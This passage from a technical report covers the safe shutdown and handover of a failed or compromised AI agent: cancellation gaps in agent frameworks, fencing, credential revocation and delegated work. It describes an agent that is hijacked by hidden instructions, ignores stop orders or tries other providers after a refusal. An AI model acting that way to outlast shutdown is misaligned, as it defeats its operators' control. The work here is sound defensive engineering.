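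The disadvantage is that a grant can stay valid after the authority behind it has ended. In one test, the approval service issued a grant at time 10 that was valid until time 12. The owner withdrew the approval at time 11, but the grant still worked until it expired. So after B takes over, it must wait until all of A's unused grants have expired, much as it would for a lease. If a grant lasts τ seconds and each clock is within ε seconds of the true time, the wait is at most τ + 2ε seconds. For a one-second grant and clocks accurate to 10 milliseconds, that is 1.02 seconds.

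Very short grants can expire before the agent uses them. In a test with 16 workers on separate targets, at least 95% of requests finished within a tenth of a second when each worker ran as its own program, but almost none did when the workers shared one program. The agent's software should request the grant only after the model has decided what to do, because a single model call could outlast the grant.

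### Effects that a fence cannot prevent

A fence cannot undo actions that took effect before it was in place, such as disclosing a customer's details to another company. To keep A from obtaining more private data after the handover, services must check its read requests as well as its write requests.

A fence also protects only the services that have one. If the payment service refuses A's refund, A may try a second payment provider, which will pay if it has no fence and accepts A's key. The agents that published to the test system after a refusal were following their instructions, but they show how readily an agent looks for another way to finish its task. If a service has no fence, the shop has to stop A or take away A's credentials for that service.

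## Stopping the old agent's processes

If a service cannot check fencing tokens, the shop has to stop A before B can safely send a refund. Stopping A is worthwhile even if every service checks tokens, because A could still read customer data and run up bills for model calls. The bluntest way to stop it is to cut the power, as people do in server clusters (groups of machines that can take over each other's work).

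### Powering off the suspect machine

In a simple cluster, one machine runs a service while another stands by. If the first stops responding, the cluster software turns it off with a remote-controlled switch before starting the service on the second. Engineers call this *STONITH*, short for "shoot the other node in the head" (a node is a machine in the cluster). They also call it fencing. Unlike a fencing token, which lets the payment service refuse A's request, STONITH prevents A from sending one.

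Red Hat's *Configure Fencing*, a guide to the cluster software Pacemaker, explains that the software powers off unresponsive machines because they may still be accessing data. Pacemaker also powers off responsive machines if a service on them will not shut down.

A milder method leaves the machine running but cuts off its access to the network or a shared disk. An administrator then has to find and fix the fault and restart the machine, according to Red Hat's *Fencing*. The equivalent for an agent would be to disconnect its container (the isolated environment it runs in) from the network. This would preserve the agent's memory for inspection, but the agent could act again if someone restored the connection.

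### Confirming that the power is off

The command to cut the power can get lost or fail, so the standby machine has to wait for confirmation. By default, Pacemaker allows 60 seconds for the whole operation, including retries, so it can't retry if the first attempt hangs for the full minute.

The confirmation must also be accurate. Many servers have a small built-in controller that can switch them off remotely. The Pacemaker program for one common type of controller comes with a warning that it might report success before the power is off. A standby machine that started at that moment could briefly run alongside the old one.

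A machine cannot reliably confirm its own shutdown either. SUSE's *Fencing and STONITH* explains that the machine would have to send the confirmation before shutting down. If the shutdown then failed, the rest of the cluster would already have a false confirmation. An agent that replies "I have stopped" presents the same problem, so the confirmation should come from whatever runs the agent's process.

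Red Hat adds three conditions for the device that cuts the power:

- It should not depend on the network that the cluster uses, because a network fault is one of the main reasons for needing it.
- It should not share a power supply with its target. If both lose power, the cluster cannot tell whether the target is off or only unreachable.
- It should not need the target to work properly. A device that logs in to the machine and asks it to shut down is suitable only for testing.

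If no confirmation arrives, the software retries indefinitely while all other operations on the cluster's services wait, according to SUSE. A person can end the wait by checking that the machine is off and entering a command to confirm it. SUSE's tool for this is called "meatware". Administrators can also turn fencing off, but Red Hat calls this completely inappropriate for real use because the software then assumes that failed machines are off.

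The shop faces the same choice if it tries to kill A and gets no confirmation. Unless the payment service can refuse A's requests, B should hold the refund until someone has checked.

### When two machines shut each other down

In a cluster of two machines, a broken connection can make each machine shut down the other, leaving both off. Larger clusters mostly avoid this because only a group with a quorum may start a shutdown. For two-machine clusters, Red Hat's *Fencing delays* recommends making one side wait. If shutting down machine 2 requires a 10-second wait and shutting down machine 1 requires none, machine 2 will usually stay on. The delay can also be random or favour the machine running the more important work. These delays make a double shutdown less likely but do not rule it out.

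The shutdown command may also fail to arrive. Bottomley (2004) points out in *Stonith Devices* that a network fault separating two machines is likely to cut the path to the power switch as well.

Both problems occurred at the code-hosting service GitHub on December 22, 2012. GitHub's *Downtime last Saturday* (2012) explains that the company kept its users' files on pairs of servers. One server in each pair was active and copied every change to the other. The second server would power off the active one before taking over.

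The trouble began with a separate failure to tell whether something had stopped. While investigating a fault, the network vendor terminated a program on one of two linked switches. The other switch stopped receiving heartbeats, but the link between them still looked active. It therefore could not treat its partner as dead and take over smoothly, and instead began working alone. The network had to reorganise itself, which blocked traffic between many of the servers for about 90 seconds. This is the delay that Kleppmann cites in his essay on locks. The file servers then reacted as follows:

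1. Many servers lost contact with their partners, sent commands to power them off and tried to take over.
2. The network failed to deliver some of these commands.
3. When the network recovered, both servers in a number of pairs were set to be active, and they shut each other down.

GitHub then had to work out which server in each pair had been active, because that one had the latest data. Central logs usually showed which one it was. When they didn't, engineers started one server without its file service and read its local logs. The site stayed offline during the recovery, which took more than five hours.

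This was still the better of the two possible failures, since two servers writing to the same data could have corrupted it beyond repair. Afterwards, GitHub decided to disable automatic takeovers before any change to its network switches. The servers in a pair communicated over the ordinary network, and GitHub began working with its hosting provider on this underlying weakness.

The same method had failed in a different way at GitHub almost three years earlier. According to GitHub's *A Note on the Recent Outages* (2010), an overloaded file server stopped sending heartbeats, and its partner did not kill it quickly enough. The storage did not move across cleanly, and the pair ended up in split-brain.

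### Asking a program to stop and forcing it

Cutting the power is rarely a practical way to stop a single AI agent, because A's machine may be running dozens of other agents or may belong to a hosting company. Operators therefore usually try to stop only A's run, which they can do in two ways.

*Cooperative cancellation* sends the program a request to stop, which the program has to detect and act on. In *forced cancellation*, the operating system ends the program's process whether or not the program responds. On Linux, the usual signals are SIGTERM for cooperative cancellation and SIGKILL for forced cancellation.

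A cooperative stop gives A a chance to finish cleanly and record what it has done, but it may never work if A is stuck. A forced stop works on a stuck program, but it may interrupt A after it has sent the refund but before it has recorded it. B then has to work out what happened from A's last note. A reasonable compromise is to ask A to stop, wait a short fixed time, then kill the process and check that it has gone. Even then, a request that has already left the machine will continue to the payment service.

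Many agent programs offer only the cooperative kind, and their "cancelled" message may appear while part of the agent is still running.

### Tests of six agent frameworks

Khan's tests of six open-source agent frameworks show how this happens. Each test was the smallest program that could reveal one kind of failure. It used ordinary functions in place of a language model, so the results were repeatable and any failure came from the framework. Each tool wrote a log entry at its commit point to record exactly when its effect took place.

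Before running each test, Khan fixed a rule for what would count as a violation:

| Test | Violation |
| --- | --- |
| Approval | An effect takes place while the run is paused for approval |
| Rejection | The effect has already taken place when a person rejects it |
| Resumption | An effect from before the pause takes place again afterwards |
| Cancellation | An effect takes place after the caller has learned that the run is cancelled |
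| Timeout | An effect takes place after the caller has learned that time has run out |

Cancellation and timeouts matter most for a handover, because an operator is likely to start B as soon as the framework reports that A has stopped. Each of the six frameworks had at least one set-up in which an effect occurred after a reported cancellation. Their behavior after a timeout varied more. In the table, a *blocking* tool occupies its thread until it finishes, and an *asynchronous* tool regularly lets other tasks run.

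| Framework | Late effect after cancelling a blocking tool | Late effect after cancelling an asynchronous tool | Result of a timeout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LangGraph (Python) | Yes | No | Late effect |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No result | No late effect |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Late effect |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | No late effect with asynchronous tools; does not allow its built-in timeout on blocking tools |
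| CrewAI | Yes | No result | Reports the timeout only after the effect has taken place |
| LangGraph.js | Does not apply | Yes | Late effect |

LangGraph and the Microsoft framework had no built-in time limit for a whole run in the versions tested, so Khan imposed one from outside, as developers commonly do.

#### Why cancelled tools keep running

Python programs often handle many tasks in a single thread, switching to another task whenever one has to wait. Cancelling a task interrupts it at its next waiting point. A blocking tool has no such points and would hold up every other task, so frameworks run it in a separate *worker thread*. When the run is cancelled, the framework stops waiting for the thread's result, but the thread keeps running.

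Suppose A's refund tool runs in a worker thread for three seconds before sending the request. An operator cancels the run after one second, and the framework immediately reports that the cancellation succeeded. Two seconds later the thread still sends the refund, and B may already have sent one too.

JavaScript programs running on Node have this problem even without a separate thread. Node represents unfinished work as a *promise*, and nothing outside the work can interrupt it. The standard way to cancel is an *AbortSignal*, which works only if the code checks for it and stops. In the test, LangGraph.js acknowledged the signal, but the tool's effect still took place afterwards.

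Whether cancellation works can therefore depend on the programming language and on how the particular tool is written. An operator can't tell either from a "cancelled" message.

#### What the differences mean

CrewAI passes the strict timeout test, but only because it keeps the caller waiting past the deadline until the tool has finished. A late report is safer for a handover than a false one, since B will not start too soon, but the timeout no longer limits how long the tool runs or the caller waits. The OpenAI framework avoids the problem by not letting developers set its built-in timeout on a tool that the framework could not stop. This is probably the best of the four outcomes because the developer discovers the problem before the agent runs.

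All five frameworks that can pause for approval before an action let a parallel action take effect during the pause, so a rejection came too late to prevent it. In 1,200 runs with live models on LangGraph, this happened all 215 times a model issued the calls in parallel.

When resumed after a pause, both versions of LangGraph repeated the effect because they rerun the interrupted step from its beginning. LlamaIndex, the Microsoft framework and the OpenAI framework keep the completed work, so they did not repeat the effect.

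Khan ranks late effects after cancellations and timeouts as less severe than the approval failure, partly because each involves only one action already under way. During a handover, however, a single late action can pay the customer twice. The tests show that late effects can happen but don't measure how often, and newer versions of the frameworks may behave differently.

### The same test on Temporal

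Temporal is designed to survive crashes. It is used for *durable execution*, in which a program records each finished step so that another machine can continue the work. Temporal calls a step that acts on the outside world an *activity*.

Temporal describes its cancellation as cooperative. Temporal's *Cancellation* compares it to SIGTERM and states that the system does not forcefully stop the work. According to Temporal's *Activity Timeouts*, an activity receives a cancellation only when it sends a heartbeat, so an activity that sends no heartbeats never receives one.

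Khan confirmed this with two versions of the same activity, each limited to one attempt so that automatic retries could not affect the result. The version without heartbeats ran in a worker thread and committed its effect after the caller had been notified of the cancellation. The version with heartbeats received the cancellation and committed nothing.

Heartbeats therefore help with more than detecting failures. They also give the agent regular chances to receive a request to stop, though the request may arrive too late. If A sends a heartbeat every 10 seconds and an operator cancels the run just after one, A could still send the refund before the next. Temporal also warns that its software may hold back some heartbeats to reduce traffic, which delays the cancellation further.

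Temporal's timeouts had the same weakness as those of several agent frameworks. An activity that ran past its deadline committed its effect after the caller was notified of the timeout, and Temporal's log recorded that the activity had finished. The steps Temporal recorded did prevent duplicates when a run resumed. When Khan shut down the worker and made a new one replay the entire history, an effect committed before the pause happened only once.

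Moving an agent to a durable execution system solves the problem of repeated steps but not late effects. Developers still have to add heartbeats to every long activity and make the activity stop when a cancellation arrives.

### Thirteen public incidents

Khan searched the public issue trackers of all six frameworks to find out whether such failures also happen to ordinary users. Thirteen reports directly described one of the failures, all from the trackers of LangGraph, LangGraph.js and LlamaIndex. Six involved repeated work after a pause, five parallel approvals, and two cancellation.

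The two cancellation reports closely match the tests. In one, part of a LangGraph agent kept running after it received a cancellation. In the other, a LlamaIndex step ran to completion after its run was cancelled or timed out. These reports are good evidence that the problem also occurs outside the tests.

The reports don't show how common the failures are, because nobody knows how many runs had no failure. LangGraph also has the largest tracker, which makes its problems more visible. The evidence on approvals is weaker still, because those five reports describe frameworks mishandling several approvals at once, and none describes an action that took effect while a person was deciding.

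The true number of failures could be much higher, because an operator who sees a run's cancellation confirmed has little reason to check for effects that occur later.

### SoundGate

Khan also built a possible remedy called SoundGate, a separate program that has to approve every effect before a tool carries it out. The developer puts a short piece of code, a *wrapper*, around each tool that can change something. The wrapper sends SoundGate the name of the run, a key that identifies the effect, and a note of whether a person has to approve it. SoundGate then goes through these checks in order:

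1. If the run is cancelled, refuse.
2. If this run already has permission for this effect, refuse it as a duplicate.
3. If a person has rejected this effect, refuse.
4. If the effect needs approval, hold it until a person decides.
5. Otherwise, release it.

The tool acts only if the answer is "release". A thread can keep computing after a cancellation, but the first check blocks its request to send the refund. Cancelling a run also discards any effects waiting for approval, and a later approval cannot restore them.

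The wrapper took 22 lines in Python and 42 in JavaScript, and required no changes to the frameworks. With SoundGate in place, none of the violations from the earlier tests recurred on any of the six frameworks. It also held back the late effect on Temporal. In the 1,200 runs with live models, the number of actions that took effect during an approval pause fell from 215 to zero.

#### What happens when B takes over

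With SoundGate, the monitor can cancel A's run without cooperation from A or its framework, then let B start a new run. This suits a handover well, but two gaps remain.

The first is between permission and action. If SoundGate releases A's refund and A's thread then freezes, a cancellation comes too late, because the thread can resume and send the refund without another permission check. Checking a lease just before a write has the same weakness. The design is not claimed to recall effects that it has already released, and the protocol Khan describes has no message for reporting that a released effect is finished. The monitor therefore has to assume that A's released effects may still take place.

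The second gap is that SoundGate detects a repeated effect only within a single run, so that unrelated runs can use the same key without interfering. If A's refund has already gone through and B requests the same refund in a new run, SoundGate will release the second refund. B cannot avoid this by continuing A's run, because SoundGate rejects everything from a cancelled run. B should check SoundGate's log for anything already released to A, and give the payment service the same idempotency key that A would have used.

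#### Cost

In a test with simulated customer-service tasks, checking each write with SoundGate took a median of 1.1 milliseconds and at most 3.3, while the tasks took more than half a minute. SoundGate blocked none of the 20 legitimate writes, though that is a small sample.

SoundGate can also save each decision to disk before answering. In a separate load test, this raised the median to between about 7 and 11 milliseconds, which is still short compared with a model call. A shop that relies on SoundGate for handovers should use this mode, because otherwise a crash and restart could erase the record that A's run is cancelled.

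If SoundGate is unavailable, the wrapper refuses every effect. That is the safe choice, but one broken program can then stop all of the shop's agents from issuing refunds. Khan also tested a version that runs three copies of SoundGate. After he killed the leading copy, another took over within 1.9 seconds and still refused an effect that the first had already released.

#### What the proofs cover

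Khan used several tools to check SoundGate's decision rules. Some checked a mathematical model of the rules:

- Verus proved that the rules hold when requests arrive one at a time.
- TLC went through every possible order of requests for small numbers of runs and effects, which came to about 75 million states in the largest case.
- TLAPS proved that the rules hold for any number of runs and effects.

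Another tool, Loom, checked the actual program with two threads competing for access. A further test ran the same 12 million random operations on the program and the model and found no difference between them. This work uncovered two bugs that earlier tests had missed, one of which could have released the same effect twice.

The combination is strong evidence that SoundGate makes the right decisions, but it does not prove that the program matches the model in every case. The proofs also do not cover the operating system, the network connection or the software that keeps the three copies in agreement. Most importantly, they cannot show that an agent's tools request permission from SoundGate.

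### Closing the other routes

SoundGate, like a proxy that checks fencing tokens, works only if it checks every call (complete mediation). If a developer forgets to wrap a tool, A can keep using that tool after its run is cancelled. Writing a wrapper is easy, but finding every tool that needs one in a large program is much harder.

Models can add routes the developer did not plan. In one of Khan's experiments, Llama 3.3 70B called nonexistent tools in 117 of 1,000 runs. If a program sends unknown tool calls to a general-purpose handler that tries to execute them, that handler needs a wrapper too.

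There are several ways to enforce complete mediation:

| Method | What it stops | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A wrapper around each tool | Effects of the tools that have one | Any tool the developer forgot |
| An automatic scan of the code | Many direct calls that skip the wrapper | Calls chosen while the program runs, and code inside other companies' libraries |
| Network restrictions in the operating system | Connections to anything except SoundGate | Changes to shared files, and messages to other programs on the same machine |
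| Restrictions on files and local communication | Changes through these remaining channels | Channels that nobody has restricted |

The last two methods help developers notice when they have forgotten to wrap a tool. With wrappers alone, the tool works normally while skipping the checks. The operating system's restrictions make it fail the first time it tries to act. Khan tested this with an unwrapped tool that tried to write a file, contact another local program and use shared memory. All three attempts succeeded without the restrictions and failed with them.

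These restrictions are specific to Linux, and the tests used harmless local effects, whereas a real refund has to reach the payment service. If A's tools can connect only to SoundGate, another program has to send the refund after SoundGate releases it. That program would hold the payment key and need the same safeguards as the proxy in front of a service that cannot check tokens.

SoundGate also does not check actions that only read data. A cancelled agent could therefore keep collecting customers' details until somebody stopped its process or took away its access.

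### An outside gate or better frameworks

Khan's main argument for an outside gate is that the frameworks' own scheduling causes the failures. Repairs inside the frameworks would have to be written six times and keep working after every later update, while one gate worked with all six unchanged. A company that uses several frameworks can install the gate without waiting for their developers.

Handovers are another reason to prefer a gate outside the framework. The monitor often has to act because A's framework has stopped responding. A better "cancel" function inside the frozen framework would not help, but the monitor can still tell a separate gate to refuse A's requests.

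On the other hand, repairs inside the frameworks would reach developers who never install a gate. Only the framework can stop a tool's computation cleanly, release a caller that is stuck waiting, or warn a developer that a tool cannot be cancelled. The OpenAI framework's restriction on timeouts shows that such repairs are feasible, and LangGraph's developers have already fixed several bugs in the handling of parallel approvals. A framework could also add its own check before every effect, though it would have to keep that check separate from the scheduling that causes the problem.

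Other users reported similar failures, but the tests of SoundGate all come from the person who built it, so the evidence for the gate is also less independent than the evidence of the failures. I would still use a gate like this for payments and other irreversible actions, and rely on the framework's own cancellation for the rest.

The shop should close the gate before it tries to kill A. Closing the gate takes effect at once and does not depend on A, so A cannot get new permissions even if the kill fails or takes several minutes. Killing A's processes afterwards stops its computing and its reading of customer data, but does not stop work that A has already handed to subagents or placed in a queue.

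## Withdrawing credentials and delegated work

A queued job, or another program with a copy of A's token, can still pay the customer after A's process is killed.

### What outlives the process

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) uses the term *carrier* for anything that can hold an agent's authority or act on it. The table shows how some common carriers could cause a second refund.

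| Carrier | How it could still pay the customer |
| --- | --- |
| Access token | Another program that has a copy uses it |
| Subagent | It finishes the part of the job that A gave it |
| Queued job | A worker program picks it up and carries it out |
| Timer | It starts another attempt at a set time |
| Webhook (an address that a service contacts when something happens) | News of a returned parcel triggers the refund |
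| Reservation | Another program turns the money set aside into a payment |
| Prepared transaction | The payment service completes a payment it has already checked |

Prepared transactions are easy to overlook. The payment service may have checked A's token when it prepared the payment and may not check it again before completing the payment.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends passing an interruption down from an agent to its subagents. A can't do this once it has crashed, so the shop needs its own record of what A started. Alternatively, a subagent's authority can expire unless it is renewed. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes *heartbeat-bound credentials*, which work only while the parent agent regularly proves that it is still running. If A stops running, its subagents lose their access after a limited time.

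There is also less to withdraw if permissions expire when the step that needed them ends. In an example from *Lingering Authority* (2026), a coding agent gets access to a second file for one part of its task. When that part ends, the system refuses further use of the permission.

### What revoking a token does

Many web services control access through a standard called OAuth. A program sends an *access token* with each request to show that it has permission, and may also hold a *refresh token* that it can exchange for new access tokens. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) sets out the standard way to cancel either kind. The program sends the token to the *authorization server*, the system that issued it, and the server invalidates it.

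The standard requires servers to support revoking refresh tokens but only recommends that they support revoking access tokens. An operator who revokes A's refresh token may therefore leave A with an access token that works until it expires. The server also sends a success reply when it does not recognise the token, because an invalid token is already useless. An operator who submits the wrong token by mistake cannot detect the error from that reply.

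How soon the revocation takes effect depends on the kind of access token:

- A *handle* is only a reference to permissions stored at the authorization server. The payment service looks them up for every request, so it refuses A's next request after the revocation.
- A *self-contained* token carries the permissions inside it. The payment service can accept it without contacting anyone, so the token keeps working until it expires, unless the authorization server has some other way to notify the service. The standard does not define one.

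Short-lived tokens limit how long agent A can keep its access. If A's access tokens last five minutes and the operator revokes the refresh token, A loses access within five minutes. But revocation only affects future checks of the token, so a refund job that A already queued will still run if nothing checks the token again.

### How long cloud providers take

Large cloud providers store copies of permissions in many places, and the copies take time to update. Google Cloud's *Access change propagation* warns that a program may still be able to use a role that an administrator has just revoked. A change to an access policy typically takes 2 minutes to spread but can take 7 minutes or longer. If A has its access through a group, removing A from the group typically takes several minutes to take effect and can take hours. Removing a member is generally slower than adding one, so during a handover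 B may gain access before A loses it.

Programs on AWS often use temporary credentials, which last between 15 minutes and 36 hours, with a default of 12 hours, according to AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials*. An operator can cut them off sooner by revoking the sessions of a *role*, a set of permissions that programs take on temporarily. AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* explains that this adds a rule that denies all permissions to anyone who took on the role before a certain time. AWS sets that time about 30 seconds in the future because the rule takes time to spread.

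The rule applies to every user of the role, so if A and B share a role, revoking A's session also locks out B. Both can get back in by taking on the role again after the cut-off. The shop should give each agent its own role and withdraw A's permission to take on its role. The version of the rule that checks when a credential was issued does not affect requests signed with a user's permanent keys, so the operator has to disable those keys separately.

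The delays can be even longer for programs on Microsoft's cloud. Sumarigo-MSFT (2024), a Microsoft employee answering a customer's question, wrote that role changes can take up to 10 minutes to take effect. For *managed identities*, which the cloud gives to programs so they need no passwords, group or role changes can take several hours because other services cache the old information for about a day.

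Microsoft also offers tokens that last up to 28 hours instead of the usual one hour. Critical events trigger revocation in those sessions, so the shop would not have to wait for the token to expire. But this works only if every program that decides whether to let A in is notified of the event.

### Delivered but not enforced

Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, tested what happens when a revocation is received but can't reach the programs that enforce it. They built a system with eight of these programs, called *gateways*, which allow or refuse an agent's tool calls using stored copies of its permissions. Two receivers each passed revocations to four gateways. The researchers then blocked the connection between one receiver and its gateways.

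That receiver still confirmed the revocation and saved it to disk, so the sender's records showed a successful delivery. But its four gateways let through all 112 calls that reached them, out of 225 in the whole system, and every one had an effect. This happened in all 60 trials. When the researchers restored the connection, the gateways refused every call. The share of calls that got through depends on how the researchers divided them among the gateways, so it does not estimate how often such failures occur.

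They also ran an existing AI agent on ten tasks and revoked its access after its first tool call. When the gateways enforced the revocation, the agent made 31 further calls across 20 runs, and all the calls failed. When the revocation reached only the receiver, the agent made 344 further calls across 20 runs and caused 145 effects. The agent used GPT-4.1 mini, a small, old model that completed few of the tasks, so the numbers may be very different for current agents.

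The sender cannot detect the problem from its delivery records, which are the same whether or not the gateways enforce the revocation. Liu and colleagues therefore count a revocation as complete only if every listed gateway has confirmed it and a separate check of the affected systems has found no effects during a set period. They compared this rule with simpler ones in eight cases they designed, only one of which was a complete revocation. The full rule was right in all eight cases, while accepting the receiver's confirmation gave the wrong answer in seven and accepting the gateways' confirmations gave the wrong answer in five.

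In the shop, B should therefore wait for the gateways to confirm that they now refuse A. If that takes too long, the shop can run a live permission check on each call in the meantime.

### Agents that also work for others

A may have delegated work to an agent that other agents also use. Suppose F checks orders for fraud on behalf of both A and D, an agent that handles exchanges. If the shop cuts off every agent working under A, it also interrupts F's work for D.

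Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose a more precise rule, under which an agent keeps its authority as long as at least one valid chain of delegation connects it to a trusted source. Let *G* be the network of delegations and R(G) the set of agents that such chains can reach. If the shop withdraws the delegation *e* from A to F, the agents that lose their authority are those in

R(G) but not in R(G without e).

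F is in both sets because it still has its delegation from D, so it keeps its authority. If A had been F's only source of authority, F would lose its authority, and so would any agent that depended on F alone, even one at another company.

A program must calculate the combined effect of several withdrawals. If the shop withdraws both A's and D's delegations to F, F should lose its authority. But a program that checks each withdrawal separately treats the other delegation as still valid and lets F continue. In tests on randomly generated networks, separate calculations missed at least one agent that should have lost its authority in about 21% of the sampled combinations of withdrawals.

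The researchers also replayed 500 runs of workflows built with LangGraph. In 320 withdrawals where an agent had another source of authority, VERA's rule always preserved that agent, while cutting off everything below the withdrawn delegation always removed it. The second method would do this by definition, so the test mainly shows that the software applies the rule correctly to real records. There is some evidence that the distinction matters in practice, as 8 of 18 suitable networks extracted from public LangGraph applications included an agent with more than one source of authority.

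The rule does not fit agents that need approval from two sources at once, and VERA relies on other systems to deliver revocations. The rule also determines only which agents may continue, not which of their queued jobs should run. For example, F may be entitled to keep working for D while still having A's refund job in its queue.

### The queued refund

Zhu and Wang use a counterexample to show why the usual signs of a successful shutdown are not enough. In a version adapted to the shop, A places a refund job in F's queue and reserves $150 at the payment service before the handover. The operator then cancels A's task and receives a confirmation, revokes A's token, and sees A's process exit. All three steps succeed, but the queue had already accepted the job, so F picks it up and turns the reservation into a payment.

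Shutting F down would prevent the refund but would also stop its work for D. Leaving F alone would let A's authority live on through F. Zhu and Wang's protocol is meant to avoid both problems by retiring one *root*, the original grant of authority behind A's work, and then tracing everything that still depends on it. It has four main stages:

1. *Retire the epoch.* A central ledger marks A's grant as retired and raises its epoch, say from 7 to 8. In the same step, it fixes a list of every service and queue that work under the grant could reach, and another of every message under the grant that an agent or service has already sent to another system. Nobody can now issue or pass on authority under epoch 7. F can still pay the customer, however, because the payment service has not yet changed its rules.
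2. *Fence each provider.* Each service starts refusing actions under epoch 7 at the last point where it can still stop them. If the payment service accepted a refund just before its fence went up, that refund stands, and the service has to issue a receipt for it. Each service only needs to know the order of its own events, so the services' clocks need not agree.
3. *Account for messages in transit.* The queue may report that it is empty just after it has sent a message, and the payment service may report that it has no work just before the message arrives. Both reports are true, but a refund is still on its way. Each message therefore has its own identifier and must have exactly one recorded ending. Either a listed job accepted it, a fence refused it, or it expired.
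4. *Combine the evidence.* A verifier checks the signed reports from all the services and gives one of three answers.

| Answer | Meaning | What the shop should do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quiescent | Every fence is up, and the evidence accounts for all old work and messages | Rely on A's old grant causing no new effects |
| Not quiescent | The verifier has found something that is still open | Close it or move it to another grant |
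| Indeterminate | Evidence is missing or contradictory | Get the evidence or isolate the service |

If the verifier has found an open job, it returns "not quiescent" even if a report from another service is missing. A timeout never changes "not quiescent" or "indeterminate" to "quiescent".

"Quiescent" means that A's old grant can cause no further payment, whether or not the customer has already been paid. B can therefore read the payment record without A's work changing it afterwards. B also has the receipts from stage 2, which list what the services accepted during the shutdown.

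Zhu and Wang prove that the verifier never wrongly answers "quiescent" if their assumptions hold. The most demanding assumption is that the ledger lists every service A could have used. Because the verifier is so cautious, a single service can keep the answer at "indeterminate" forever if it offers no fence, expiry date or reliable way to check its status. Two shutdowns can then look identical to any observer even though a payment is still pending in only one of them, as with the silent agent in the refund example.

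#### Keeping work that has another basis

The protocol lets work with independent authority continue, job by job. Each job's record lists every combination of grants sufficient to authorize it and the combination in use. If both A and D asked for a fraud check, either grant might be enough. If the check is running under A's grant when the shop retires that grant, F can continue only after switching the job to D's.

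This switch has to happen in a single step that confirms D's grant is still valid, leaves the job and its limits unchanged, and produces a receipt for the verifier. If D's grant were merely available, F could finish work under A's authority and later claim that it had been acting for D. A job that needs both grants at once cannot continue after A's is retired.

The shop would learn from VERA that F may keep working, and Zhu and Wang's protocol would determine which of its jobs may continue. If B is going to send the refund itself, the shop should not move A's refund job to another grant, because the customer would then get two refunds.

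#### Tests of late effects

Zhu and Wang tested their software in 17 cases. The most useful ones compare different ways of stopping an effect that a worker program had already scheduled:

| What the controller did | Cases | Late effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancelled the task | 2 | Went through in both |
| Cancelled the task and retired the epoch | 1 | Went through |
| Cancelled the task, retired the epoch and put up a fence | 2 | Refused in both |
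| The same, then restarted the ledger | 1 | Refused |
| The same, but the request came from a process with an outdated copy of the ledger | 1 | Refused |

In the first three rows, the worker attempted the effect even after confirming the cancellation, and only the fence made a difference. This fits Khan's finding that agent frameworks can report a cancellation while a tool is still running.

The other cases covered problems such as missing evidence, messages in transit and a switch to another grant. All 17 outcomes matched what the researchers had specified beforehand. A separately written checker agreed with each result and rejected all 44 records that the researchers had falsified to test it.

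This small test suite is better evidence that the software follows its own rules than that the protocol would work in a company. The tests ran locally, produced only harmless entries in a file, and involved no outside provider. Names such as "queue" and "payment service" would only stand for simulated components in such a test. The tests don't cover listing every service an agent can reach or persuading other companies to add fences and receipts, which would probably be the hardest parts in practice.

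### When the old agent does not cooperate

So far, A has been slow, frozen or cut off. It might also be compromised, for example by instructions hidden in a customer's message, or carry on after an order to stop. Gosmar and colleagues point out that nobody can trust a compromised agent to report its own failure.

Several of the methods above depend on A's cooperation. A request to cancel works only if A's program acts on it, and a lease that A times itself works only if A stops when the lease expires. Until an OAuth revocation has reached every server, some may still accept the token, so revocation depends on A not using it. Lodderstedt and colleagues tell programs not to use a revoked token, but a hostile program may ignore this, and the authors do not present revocation as a defence against stolen tokens. Heartbeat-bound credentials lapse if A stops running, but a compromised agent that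 is still running can continue to prove that it is alive, so somebody else has to revoke its credentials.

Other methods do not need A's cooperation, because another program enforces them. They still fail if that program is compromised or if A can reach a service without passing through it. The table shows what each system assumes.

| System | Where enforcement takes place | Main assumptions |
| --- | --- | --- |
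| Revocation at gateways (Liu and colleagues) | The gateways in front of the tools | An attacker cannot forge signatures, alter the gateways or hide all the evidence |
| VERA (Liu and colleagues) | Whoever receives the agent's request | The companies running the agents sign honest records, and news of the revocation arrives |
| Retiring a root (Zhu and Wang) | The fence at each service | The agent and its subagents may be hostile, but the ledger, the fences and the programs that report on each service are sound |
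| Authority epochs (Shajari) | The last checkpoint before the effect | The checkpoint can stop the epoch from changing between the check and the effect |
| SoundGate (Khan) | A gate in front of the tools | Every effect passes through the gate |

Zhu and Wang make the most pessimistic assumptions about the agent. They assume it can control its own planning and that of its subagents, create new subagents just before the shutdown, and present other grants as the basis for its work. Their guarantee still holds because what counts as authorized depends on the ledger and the services. It would fail if the fence were compromised or a service were missing from the list.

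A compromised agent is much easier to cut off if an intermediary, such as the proxy that checks fencing tokens, holds the keys to the services. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes other designs of this kind. The shop can then end A's access at the intermediary without A's cooperation. If A did hold keys, the shop has to replace every key A could have read, including any meant for B.

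## Settling actions whose outcome is unknown

Once the shop has cut A off, A can't send another refund request, but B doesn't know whether the customer has the $150. A may never have sent the request, or the request may still be on its way to the payment service. The service may already have paid the refund, without the payment showing yet in the records B can read. A service that checks fencing tokens can refuse a request that is still on its way when it arrives. Many services don't check them, so B needs a next step that is safe in all three cases.

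### At most once, at least once and effectively once

A sender that gets no reply can follow one of two rules. Under *at-most-once* execution, it never repeats a request, so the customer gets one refund or none, while under *at-least-once* execution, it repeats the request until a reply arrives, so the customer gets one refund or several. The rule has to cover A and B together, because if each follows at-most-once separately and sends the refund once, the customer may still receive two.

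Some actions, such as setting an order's status to "refunded", are *idempotent*, meaning they are harmless to repeat, so at-least-once execution suits them. At-most-once execution suits a promotional e-mail, which few customers will miss. A refund needs *exactly-once* execution, which the sender cannot guarantee on its own when replies get lost. Engineers instead build *effectively-once* execution, in which the sender repeats the request until it gets a reply, and the service recognises the repeats and pays only once.

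### How idempotency keys work

The service recognises a repeat by its idempotency key. The sender creates this key, and Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, a guide from the payment company, recommends a long random string. Version 1 of Stripe's interface treats requests with a key as follows:

- *First request.* Stripe carries it out and saves the reply.
- *Repeat with the same details.* Stripe returns the saved reply and does nothing else.
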